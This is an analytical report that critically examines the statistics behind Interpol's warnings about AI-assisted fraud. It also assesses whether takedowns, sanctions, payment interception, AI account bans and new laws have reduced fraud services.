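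Researchers could use customer records from phishing services to separate the effect of AI from that of the service itself. Darcula, for example, was already well established when it added generative AI. If its records became available, researchers could check whether more newcomers joined afterwards, whether they succeeded more often, and whether they used the AI feature at all. If activity rose only among existing customers, that would suggest AI had increased their output rather than lowered the skill needed. Researchers could also compare Darcula with similar services without AI, since its customer numbers might have risen anyway.

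Researchers could test the skill barrier more directly by giving inexperienced volunteers a simulated fraud, with no real victims, and randomly assigning them a chatbot, a ready-made kit, both or neither. The phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues didn't measure how much AI improves a novice's performance. The test would need to score each skill separately and include tasks such as recruiting a partner and arranging to receive a payment. If volunteers with only a kit did about as well as those with both, AI would be adding little for beginners. If the chatbot group did better only at writing, AI would have lowered the barrier only for that skill.

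## How much do AI-assisted scams earn, and how much fraud involves AI?

Interpol supports its warnings about AI mostly with figures on money and case numbers, which don't measure offenders' skill. The best known is its estimate that AI-assisted fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud. Interpol gives this as a reason to expect such fraud to spread, and cites a 13 January 2026 blog post by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company.

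A day later, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence presented the same comparison to a US Senate committee. The details below come from the *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026).

### The Chainalysis comparison

Chainalysis divided cryptocurrency scams into those with visible blockchain links to sellers of AI tools and those without. The sellers were often Chinese vendors on Telegram who offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models.

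| Measure | Linked to AI vendors | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | USD 3.2 million | USD 719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | USD 4,838 | USD 518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 figure is therefore a ratio of revenues. Chainalysis can see money reaching a scammer's wallets, but it can't see most of what the scammer spends on wages, premises and bribes. An operation that takes in 4.5 times as much money may also employ several times as many people. Interpol probably didn't introduce the word "profitable", because PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributes it to the Chainalysis post. Burns Koven told the Senate about "revenue", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* also uses that word.

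Daily revenue and daily transfers both differ by a factor of about nine, so the typical payment seems to have been about the same size in both groups. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average. Similar payment sizes would fit Chainalysis's main interpretation, that AI lets scammers deal with more victims at once. They give less support to Burns Koven's further suggestion that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive, since more persuasive scammers might also get larger payments.

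Chainalysis compared different operations. It had no count of the people each one contacted, so it could not calculate what share of them paid. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further than the data supports when it describes the result as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

### Larger groups may simply buy more tools

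A large scam operation has more workers to equip and more money to spend on software. It also makes more payments, so analysts have more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor. Either factor could produce a revenue gap between operations with known payments to AI vendors and those without, even if the tools had no effect.

Here is an invented example. Suppose there are 100 scam groups, and every worker brings in USD 100,000 a year with or without AI.

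| Invented groups | Number of groups | Workers in each | Revenue of each | Groups that buy AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 40 | USD 4 million | 15 |
| Small | 80 | 5 | USD 500,000 | 5 |

In this example, the 20 groups that buy AI tools earn an average of USD 3.1 million each, and the other 80 earn an average of USD 719,000. The buyers earn 4.3 times as much even though the tools are useless.

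Chainalysis's other comparisons suggest that size does matter. Burns Koven also testified that scams using phishing kits were 688 times more effective "in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A kit that rents for a few hundred dollars is unlikely to multiply anyone's income by 688. The regular scams probably include many tiny ones, while the people who buy kits run professional operations. The figures are too crude to compare the value of fraud services with that of AI. Taken at face value, they would make a phishing kit about 150 times as valuable as AI.

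Hidden AI use could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so the group with no visible link must include some AI users. Others may use free chatbots. If AI does raise revenue, these hidden users would make the ratio too small. The published figures don't show whether this outweighs the effect of size.

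Interpol applies the ratio to financial fraud in general, but Chainalysis measured only scams paid in cryptocurrency. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 18 per cent of complaints involved cryptocurrency, but these accounted for 54 per cent of losses. The ratio may therefore be a poor guide to fake parcel texts or business email compromise.

Chainalysis could better test the effect of AI by tracking the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, or by comparing operations of similar size and age. Blockchain transactions are dated, so the data should allow this.

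In June 2026, the company again linked rising losses to increasingly profitable AI-assisted campaigns, according to AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*. It estimated that cryptocurrency scams took in at least USD 14 billion in 2025, and said the total could reach USD 17 billion once it had identified more wallets. Burns Koven had given the same two figures in January.

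### The USD 442 billion estimate

Interpol's figure for worldwide fraud losses in 2025 comes from a consumer survey for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025). Researchers questioned 46,000 adults in 42 markets, and 23 per cent said they had lost money to scammers in the past year. The alliance's *State of Scams New Zealand Report* describes the survey in that country, where 1,000 adults from an online research panel answered a 15-minute questionnaire and researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population.

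Researchers usually turn such answers into a national total by multiplying the share of people who lost money by the average loss and the number of adults. They then add the national totals together. In a hypothetical country with 10 million adults, each of 1,000 survey respondents represents 10,000 adults. If 230 respondents lost USD 500 each, the national estimate is USD 1.15 billion. If one more respondent reports losing USD 100,000, that answer adds USD 1 billion and nearly doubles the estimate.

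Researchers can exclude or cap extremely large reported losses, but some people do lose that much, particularly to investment fraud. The estimate also depends on whom the panel includes, how well people remember the past year and what they consider a scam. People may leave out a large loss they are ashamed of, or count a disappointing online purchase as a scam.

It is also unclear how much of the world the total covers. Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) attributes the USD 442 billion to consumers "from 42 countries". Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software, published the survey with the Alliance. If that wording is exact, the total excludes every other country, and Interpol was wrong to call it global.

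A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* had put losses at USD 1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 responses. If both estimates are right, losses fell by 57 per cent during a period when Interpol says fraud grew. The difference seems more likely to come from a change in the sample, the method or the handling of large losses. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters* announced a new way of measuring losses for 2026, meant to "get closer to the truth", so the next total may not be comparable either.

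The USD 442 billion figure suggests only that losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers all scams, whether or not they used AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI contributed.

### What a rise in police notices measures

The 54 per cent rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions measures police actions, because these are the alerts and requests that police send through Interpol. Interpol counted all valid ones from 2024 and 2025 that it coded as banking or financial fraud, or as commercial fraud.

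A country may issue more requests even if fraud has not increased, because it has hired fraud investigators or now asks for help with foreign suspects it would once have ignored. Small scams that local police never investigate don't add to the count, however many there are. A single request may concern a scheme with one victim or 100,000, and a request from 2025 may be about a fraud committed years before.

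The rise would also look larger than it was if Interpol's count of "valid" requests excluded withdrawn ones. Police withdraw a request when they no longer need it, for example after an arrest, and they had a year longer to withdraw those from 2024.

Losses reported to police in the United States rose by 26 per cent in 2025, according to the FBI, while Singapore's fell to about USD 721 million, according to Interpol. Reported losses are an imperfect measure of the amount of fraud, but a better one than the number of police requests.

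### US complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime from the public in 2025, with losses of USD 20.877 billion. The FBI classed 22,364 of them (2.2 per cent) as AI-related, with losses of USD 893 million (4.3 per cent of the total). The FBI did not use this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

The table gives figures for some of the main types of crime. The shares and averages are calculated from the FBI's totals, and the averages are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

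| Type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | Average loss, AI-related (USD) | Average loss, other complaints (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 145,100 | 116,800 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 18,200 | 14,600 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | 30,400 | 40,400 |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | 33,900 | 44,800 |
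| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 224,100 | 122,500 |
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | 39,900 | 20,300 |

Across all types of fraud, the average loss was about twice as high when the complaint mentioned AI. Much of this gap arises because investment fraud, where losses are large, made up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was 24 per cent higher when the complaint mentioned AI. In romance and technical support fraud, it was lower. In business email compromise, it was nearly double, but the AI-related average is based on only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

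These averages are consistent with Chainalysis's figures, which measure revenue per operation instead of loss per victim. If AI mainly helps scammers reach more people, an operation could earn far more while each victim loses about the same.

### Why the FBI's count may be wrong

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count depends on what victims notice and choose to mention. A victim may suspect a deepfake after a strange video call, but a message that a scam-centre worker translated with ChatGPT looks like any other. This may be why so few complaints about business email compromise mention AI, even though Interpol reports that criminals use it to write such emails.

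The FBI also thinks the count is too low. AI-related scams accounted for USD 632 million of more than USD 8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because some of the other scams may not have used AI.

People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, compared with 2.7 per cent for those aged 17 or younger. Criminals may use AI more often against young people, or young people may be quicker to suspect it.

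Many victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a representative survey of more than 5,100 US adults, estimates total losses at more than three times what the FBI recorded. The gap for individuals is probably wider, because the FBI's total also includes losses by businesses. Unreported fraud makes the FBI's count of AI-related cases too low, but it distorts the percentage of cases involving AI only if victims of AI-assisted fraud are more or less likely to report it than other victims.

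The count may also be too high in some respects. Some victims of fake kidnappings may wrongly assume that the caller cloned a voice. Other victims may mention AI only because the scam claimed to offer it. Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes two schemes, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, that promoted fake AI trading platforms. Their promoters used deepfake videos, but a victim of a similar scheme without deepfakes might still mention AI. Some of the labelled complaints also concern harassment or stolen data, which are not necessarily fraud.

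The USD 893 million is the total lost in cases that mention AI, and the part that AI caused could be much smaller. Even where a criminal did use AI, the FBI counts the victim's whole loss, and some of those victims would have paid without it.

### The 55 per cent figure for Africa

AI seems far more common in Interpol's figure for Africa than in complaints to the FBI. Interpol wrote in a press release of 3 August 2026 that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes on the continent, about 25 times the share of FBI complaints that involved AI.

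The percentage seems to measure how many of the responding countries had observed AI-assisted cybercrime at least occasionally. Interpol sent a survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. One chart shows how often they had observed cybercrime cases that used AI, with the options "never", "rarely", "occasionally", "frequently" and "not sure". Interpol added the 47 per cent for "occasionally" to the 8 per cent for "frequently", and described the sum as the share of cases that involved AI.

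Those percentages almost certainly refer to countries, since 17 of 36 is 47 per cent and three of 36 is 8 per cent. If so, 20 countries said that their police saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, and only three of those said frequently. The survey would then be good evidence that police in many African countries have come across AI in cybercrime, but it would not show what proportion of cases involve it, because a country where AI appeared in one case out of 50 could reasonably answer "occasionally".

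The survey answers also cover cybercrime other than fraud, including ransomware, data breaches and attacks that overload websites. Online scams, identity theft and financial fraud, and business email compromise together made up 41 per cent of the cybercrime cases reported. Response rates also varied by region, from 56 per cent of countries in East Africa to 94 per cent in West Africa.

Interpol gives the 55 per cent figure right after saying that criminals "with minimal technical expertise" now use generative AI as a weapon. But the answers behind that figure cover only how often police saw AI, not how much skill the criminals had.

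Interpol checked the survey against data from security companies, but much of the company data it published consists of malware and botnet detections, which rarely show whether a fraudster used a chatbot. Police may not be able to tell either. Only 22 per cent of digital forensic units in the survey had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 94 per cent of agencies lacked sufficient forensic tools. Some countries that answered "never" or "rarely" may have missed AI in their cases, while others may have assumed that any polished message was written by AI.

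## What has been done against these services, and has it worked?

Several recommendations at the end of Interpol's 2026 assessment concern fraud services and the criminal use of AI. Interpol wants police to map the networks behind fraud, including the technology they depend on, and to freeze payments before launderers can move the money. It asks governments to criminalise the malicious use of generative AI for impersonation and voice cloning, and to supervise cryptocurrency firms more closely, with better identity checks and real-time monitoring of transactions.

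Interpol's recommendations contain little about the people who sell the tools. Interpol names fraud-as-a-service as one reason fraud has become easier to commit, but it does not ask countries to criminalize selling phishing kits or running criminal marketplaces. It also asks nothing specific of AI developers, beyond a general call for technology companies to cooperate with banks and police.

### The Vienna commitments

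Governments at the Vienna summit endorsed a Call to Action on Combating Fraud with 13 actions, according to Telefónica's *Combating Fraud*. A British ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026) describes it as a commitment to do more to disrupt fraud and to work more closely with industry. In *What the UN Global Fraud Summit Discussions Tell Us*, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance expects the push for national anti-scam centres to be among the summit's lasting effects. The UN's crime commission later adopted a resolution on fraud, which the European Union and its 27 members co-sponsored, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS.

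The UK government's *UK member state initiative* (2026) sets out more detailed promises by ten countries, the European Union, five companies and an international banking federation. The companies, which include Meta, Google and Amazon, agreed to make reasonable checks on customers' identities, to share information about fraudsters and, where possible, to ban fraud and money muling in their terms of service. The Wilson Center reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies made commitments on prevention, detection and public awareness in a separate voluntary accord.

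These promises leave the signatories a lot of freedom. In the British text, governments "will seek to" act, with no deadlines or penalties. Neither Telegram nor Tether is on either list of signatories, although the guarantee marketplaces have depended on both.

### Lawsuits and takedowns of phishing services

When police closed LabHost in April 2024, they arrested 37 people in several countries. London's Metropolitan Police also messaged up to 800 users to say that officers knew how much they had paid and which fake sites they had used. The messages showed that a subscription leaves records, which could worry someone considering another service.

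It is unclear how many of LabHost's customers gave up fraud, but they could have switched to other services. Darcula and Tycoon 2FA were both operating when LabHost closed, and Darcula's customers were collecting card details on a large scale at about that time.

Google sued the people behind Lighthouse in November 2025, and within days it announced that the service had shut down. A civil suit can't send anyone to prison, and Google did not know the defendants' names. But it can use a court order to help persuade hosting companies and other suppliers to cut off a service, which may be the most an American company can do about developers in China.

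The rival service Outsider stayed in business after the Lighthouse suit, and the 9,000 fake websites that Google connected to it date from roughly the next six months. These sites show that customers could still get a similar kit. They don't prove that Lighthouse's customers moved to Outsider, because Outsider had existed since at least 2023 and Google published no matching count for the six months before the suit. Google sued Outsider's makers in June 2026, and the FBI dismantled the service.

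The success of enforcement seems to depend heavily on where the seller lives. British police were able to arrest LabHost's creator, and Spain's Guardia Civil was able to dismantle the GXC Team. The developers of Lighthouse and Outsider may have lost their websites and Telegram channels, but if they are still free, they still have their code, their contacts and their knowledge of the business.

### Huione, Tudou and Xinbi

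The guarantee marketplaces provide the clearest evidence that criminals move elsewhere instead of stopping. Governments and Telegram acted against three large ones in less than 18 months.

| Date | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The US Treasury began to cut Huione off from American banks, and Telegram banned thousands of its channels | Huione closed its marketplace and encouraged vendors to move to Tudou |
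| May 2025 | Telegram banned Xinbi's channels | Xinbi rebuilt within days |
| January 2026 | Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested the chairman of Prince Group, a conglomerate accused of running scam compounds | Tudou closed, and Xinbi became the largest marketplace |
| March 2026 | The United Kingdom sanctioned Xinbi | Xinbi continued to trade |
| September 2026 | The United States sanctioned Xinbi and seized channels and money | Xinbi told users it would switch to another stablecoin |

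Huione seems to have prepared for its closure. It bought a 30 per cent stake in Tudou in December 2024, five months before Telegram banned Huione, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). *The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare, reports that after the ban Tudou's transaction activity rose about seventyfold and Xinbi's daily traffic rose by about 90 per cent. Within weeks, more than 30 marketplaces were competing for Huione's vendors.

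In *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, the US Treasury also acknowledges that criminals moved to Xinbi after the department acted against Huione's payment business. Xinbi offered "substantially similar services to an overlapping customer base".

Tudou's closure is harder to credit to any one government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic linked the closure to British and American sanctions on Prince Group, and to the police campaign that ended in the arrest of the group's chairman. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, gives more importance to pressure from Chinese police in his article for RUSI. China later obtained the extradition of Huione Group's chairman as well. Although it is one of the governments that have done most against these marketplaces, it is not among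 the ten countries in the British-led partnership.

### Did the volume fall?

A rough calculation suggests that trade didn't fall much after Huione closed. RUSI puts Tudou's total at USD 14.6 billion, while Flare puts it at roughly USD 12 billion. If nearly all of that came in the eight months between Huione's closure and Tudou's own, Tudou handled USD 50 to 60 million a day. Huione's USD 31 billion averaged about USD 21 million a day over four years, although its daily trade was probably well above that by the end.

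It is less clear what happened to trade after Tudou closed. According to RUSI, Xinbi was handling about USD 35 million a day in mid-2026, less than the estimate for Tudou alone. Trade may have fallen or spread among smaller marketplaces. Xinbi had also introduced its own wallet by then, and analysts may not have identified all the new addresses.

Changes in volume are also a poor measure of the supply of fraud tools, because most of the volume probably comes from laundering. The Hacker News cites a Chainalysis estimate that sellers of scam technology received at least USD 375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024. A marketplace could lose half its launderers and most of its volume while customers bought as many deepfakes and phishing pages as before.

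### Telegram, Tether and the seizure of September 2026

Telegram has changed its policy since it banned Huione. In May 2025 it said that it always removes scamming and money laundering when it finds them. Later, when asked why it had not closed Xinbi's new channels, it said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee marketplaces. Reddick writes that Telegram never acted against Xinbi despite researchers' pleas, but RUSI and Flare both report that it banned Xinbi in May 2025. Reddick, RUSI and Flare agree that Xinbi then operated on Telegram for more than a year.

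The US action in September 2026 went further than earlier ones. A court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and investigators took USD 52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. Tether helped them seize two wallets, holding USD 12 million, that Xinbi used to collect payments from vendors. The Treasury also sanctioned the companies behind SafeW and XinbiPay, the messaging app and wallet that Xinbi had promoted.

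The money seized equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, too little to ruin the marketplace's customers as a group. The loss of the channels and of users' trust may do more damage. Xinbi promises to keep deposits safe, but its operators complained to users that unfreezing the money was "far more difficult and lengthy than anticipated".

Robinson calls the pursuit of individual marketplaces "whack-a-mole", and argues that governments should require Telegram to close them and stablecoin companies to freeze their wallets. Elliptic, which helped the US Secret Service with the Xinbi seizure, sells blockchain tracing and would benefit from such rules. The argument is still good, because every large marketplace has needed a place to advertise and a currency that customers accept. Its main weakness is that marketplaces could switch to other platforms and currencies. Xinbi plans to move to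 USDD, which will show whether vendors will accept a less familiar currency. Robinson told Reddick that relaunching under sanctions would be "very challenging".

### Stopping the payment

Interpol's stop-payment system, I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments), targets the stolen money rather than the tools used in the fraud. Police in the victim's country use Interpol's channels to ask police in the country where the money went to trace and block it before the criminals can withdraw it or send it on. The system covers bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

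In July 2024, a company in Singapore sent USD 42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste after receiving an email that appeared to come from a supplier. Interpol put the two countries' authorities in touch through I-GRIP, and Timor-Leste intercepted USD 39 million. Investigators there later arrested seven people and recovered another USD 2 million, bringing the total recovered to about 97 per cent of the money.

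The Singapore case shows what I-GRIP can do, but the result was unusually good and shouldn't be treated as typical. The sum was large enough to get the authorities' attention, and most of it was still recoverable when they acted. Interpol reports more than 1,000 I-GRIP requests a year in 2024 and 2025, but not how many succeeded or what share of the money victims got back.

Speed also matters within a single country. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) describes anti-scam centres in Singapore and Hong Kong where bank staff and police work side by side and stop money before it leaves. This is useful against hired services and AI because a bank can block a transfer without knowing who built the fake website or whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

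It works less well when the victim doesn't notice the fraud. A company usually discovers a missing supplier payment when the real supplier asks for it. Someone who believes in a fake investment may keep paying for months and even argue with a bank that tries to help.

### The police operations of 2026

Interpol coordinated two large operations against online crime in 2026. In Operation First Light, police raided premises, froze accounts and used I-GRIP against scams and the laundering of their proceeds. They identified more than 142,000 victims (*Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*, 2026). Operation Serengeti III, in Africa, also targeted ransomware (*Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million*, 2026). The table adds Haechi VI, a 2025 operation that Interpol includes in its assessment.

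| Operation | Dates | Countries and territories | Arrests | Money in USD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haechi VI | 2025 | 40 | 32,835 | 439 million recovered |
| First Light 2026 | 15 January to 30 April 2026 | 97 | 5,811 | 293 million intercepted |
| Serengeti III | 29 June to 31 August 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | More than 105 million recovered |

The number of arrests depends heavily on who takes part and what they count. Haechi VI involved fewer than half as many countries as First Light but produced more than five times as many arrests. Police were probably not five times as effective in 2025, and a few countries with large domestic campaigns could account for most of the difference.

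Arrest totals also count the developer of a phishing kit the same as a student who lent a bank account to a launderer. Removing the developer could affect thousands of frauds, while the launderer can quickly find another student. Some people arrested in scam centres may be trafficking victims, and others may never face charges.

In Serengeti III, police recovered more than a quarter of the USD 385 million in losses linked to the crimes, if the recoveries and losses come from the same cases. First Light's USD 293 million is less than a tenth of one per cent of the USD 442 billion that Interpol cites for annual losses. That estimate is doubtful, but even if it were ten times too high, the share would still be below one per cent. A similar operation in 2024 seized USD 257 million, according to Interpol's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams*. The 14 per cent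 increase could reflect better policing, more participating countries or more stolen money to find.

None of these figures measures how much fraud the operations prevented. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime makes the same complaint about financial crime controls in general, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year while confiscations stay small and nobody measures how much crime the controls prevent.

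### Operation Shadow Storm

Interpol and the United Kingdom announced a longer-term task force, Operation Shadow Storm, at the Vienna summit. Investigators will pool information about bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles, then freeze accounts, close communication channels and raid premises. They will start with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, according to the UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026).

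Interpol said in its press release for the assessment that police regularly shut down scam centres, but that the leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. Mapping their accounts and suppliers could help identify them, and it also puts Interpol's first recommendation into practice. The British announcement sets no target for the task force, so its success will be hard to judge unless Interpol reports more than arrests.

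Raids alone may not be enough to stop scam centres. Between February and December 2025, China, Myanmar and Thailand demolished 635 scam-centre buildings in Myanmar's KK Park and emptied another compound, Yatai New City. They detained 14,000 foreigners from 54 countries. Interpol still found that scam centres were becoming more widespread and sophisticated. Reddick reports that by September 2026 American investigators were working as far away as Madagascar, where a joint operation closed 13 centres run by Chinese syndicates. The syndicates may have moved there because of pressure in Southeast Asia, or they may have expanded anyway.

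### Account bans by AI companies

AI companies can close the accounts of people who use their models for crime. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Companies also publish descriptions of the worst cases, which can help other companies and the police recognise the same methods. But a rise in bans can mean more misuse or better detection, so the totals don't show whether criminals are finding it harder to use AI.

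A banned user can switch to another company's model, buy access through a reseller, or run an open model on their own computer, which requires no account. The Chinese studio that used Claude to play thousands of people on dating apps had access to several companies' models and bought its access to Claude through resellers. Closing a reseller's account stops a criminal from using it only until another reseller is available.

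Bans probably work best against large operations, because companies can detect patterns across millions of messages. Even then, bans may mainly raise the operations' costs, as Hughes and colleagues concluded about guardrails. A beginner who asks a chatbot to translate a few friendly messages looks like any other user, so bans do least to stop the unskilled scammers Interpol's claim is about.

### New laws

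Governments and companies have mostly used old laws against the services. Google sued under a 1970 American racketeering law, and the US Treasury sanctioned Xinbi under a 2011 executive order. Using a cloned voice to obtain money is already fraud, so the separate offence of AI impersonation that Interpol recommends would mainly help when prosecutors can't prove that the impersonator was trying to get money, or when they want a longer sentence.

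The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 is more useful against sextortion. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and threatening to do so for extortion. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims limit the harm quickly, but the law does little about an extortionist abroad who sends the images directly to the victim's family.

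The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, calls on countries to criminalise the sale of programs designed mainly to break into computer systems or intercept data. This could cover a phishing kit that captures passwords and one-time codes. A fake trading platform doesn't break into anything, so prosecutors would probably have to charge its seller with helping to commit fraud.

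President Trump's executive order of March 2026 created no new offence, but told several departments to prepare an action plan by July. Britain's fraud strategy of the same month is also mostly about resources. According to the Wilson Center, it provides more than £250 million over three years and includes a £30 million centre where police, banks, telecoms operators and technology companies will work together to block scam messages and freeze accounts.

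### Do takedowns matter if the services return?

Some of the best evidence comes from action against booters, services that overload a website with traffic for a fee. Like phishing services, they let customers without technical skill rent an attack. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews almost a decade of this action. In December 2018, police seized 15 web addresses, which immediately put eight booters out of business. Earlier interventions reduced activity considerably, but often only briefly, because customers moved to other booters.

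The study also measured a larger campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. However, their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. The effect lasted six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures achieved little. Still, some operators left the market, and users became more worried about getting caught.

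A service can therefore return quickly without regaining its customers. This is the main argument for takedowns that only add expense and trouble. A regular customer who knows the sellers will soon find the new address, while a beginner may not know where to look, pay an impostor or decide that the risk is too high. If so, takedowns partly restore the barrier that the services removed, even when they hardly affect established groups.

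Pressure on payments can work in a similar way. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. The switch kept them in business, but customers who wanted to pay with an ordinary account had to learn to use cryptocurrency.

Booters are an imperfect comparison for fraud services. Booter attacks rise when more people are playing online games, which suggests that many customers are settling petty disputes. Someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars will go to more trouble than those customers to find a new supplier after a takedown. Scam centres have so much invested in buildings, workers and bribes that losing a phishing kit for a week is a minor expense.

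Police might get longer-lasting results by going after the busiest sellers rather than the communities where they advertise. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) analysed 207,244 Telegram messages that offered servers, email systems and other infrastructure. The 50 most active of the 2,010 advertisers posted 48 per cent of them. Most advertisers used only one community, but five of the ten busiest used several, so closing one would leave them with others. A fairly small number of sellers therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the study counted advertisements rather than sales, and an account is not necessarily one person.

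If takedowns were making phishing kits scarce, prices should have risen, but the prices of two services show no sign of this. LabHost charged USD 179 to USD 300 a month before it closed in 2024, and Outsider charged USD 200 in June 2026, after two more years of arrests and lawsuits. Two services are too few to establish a trend, and the kits offered different features.
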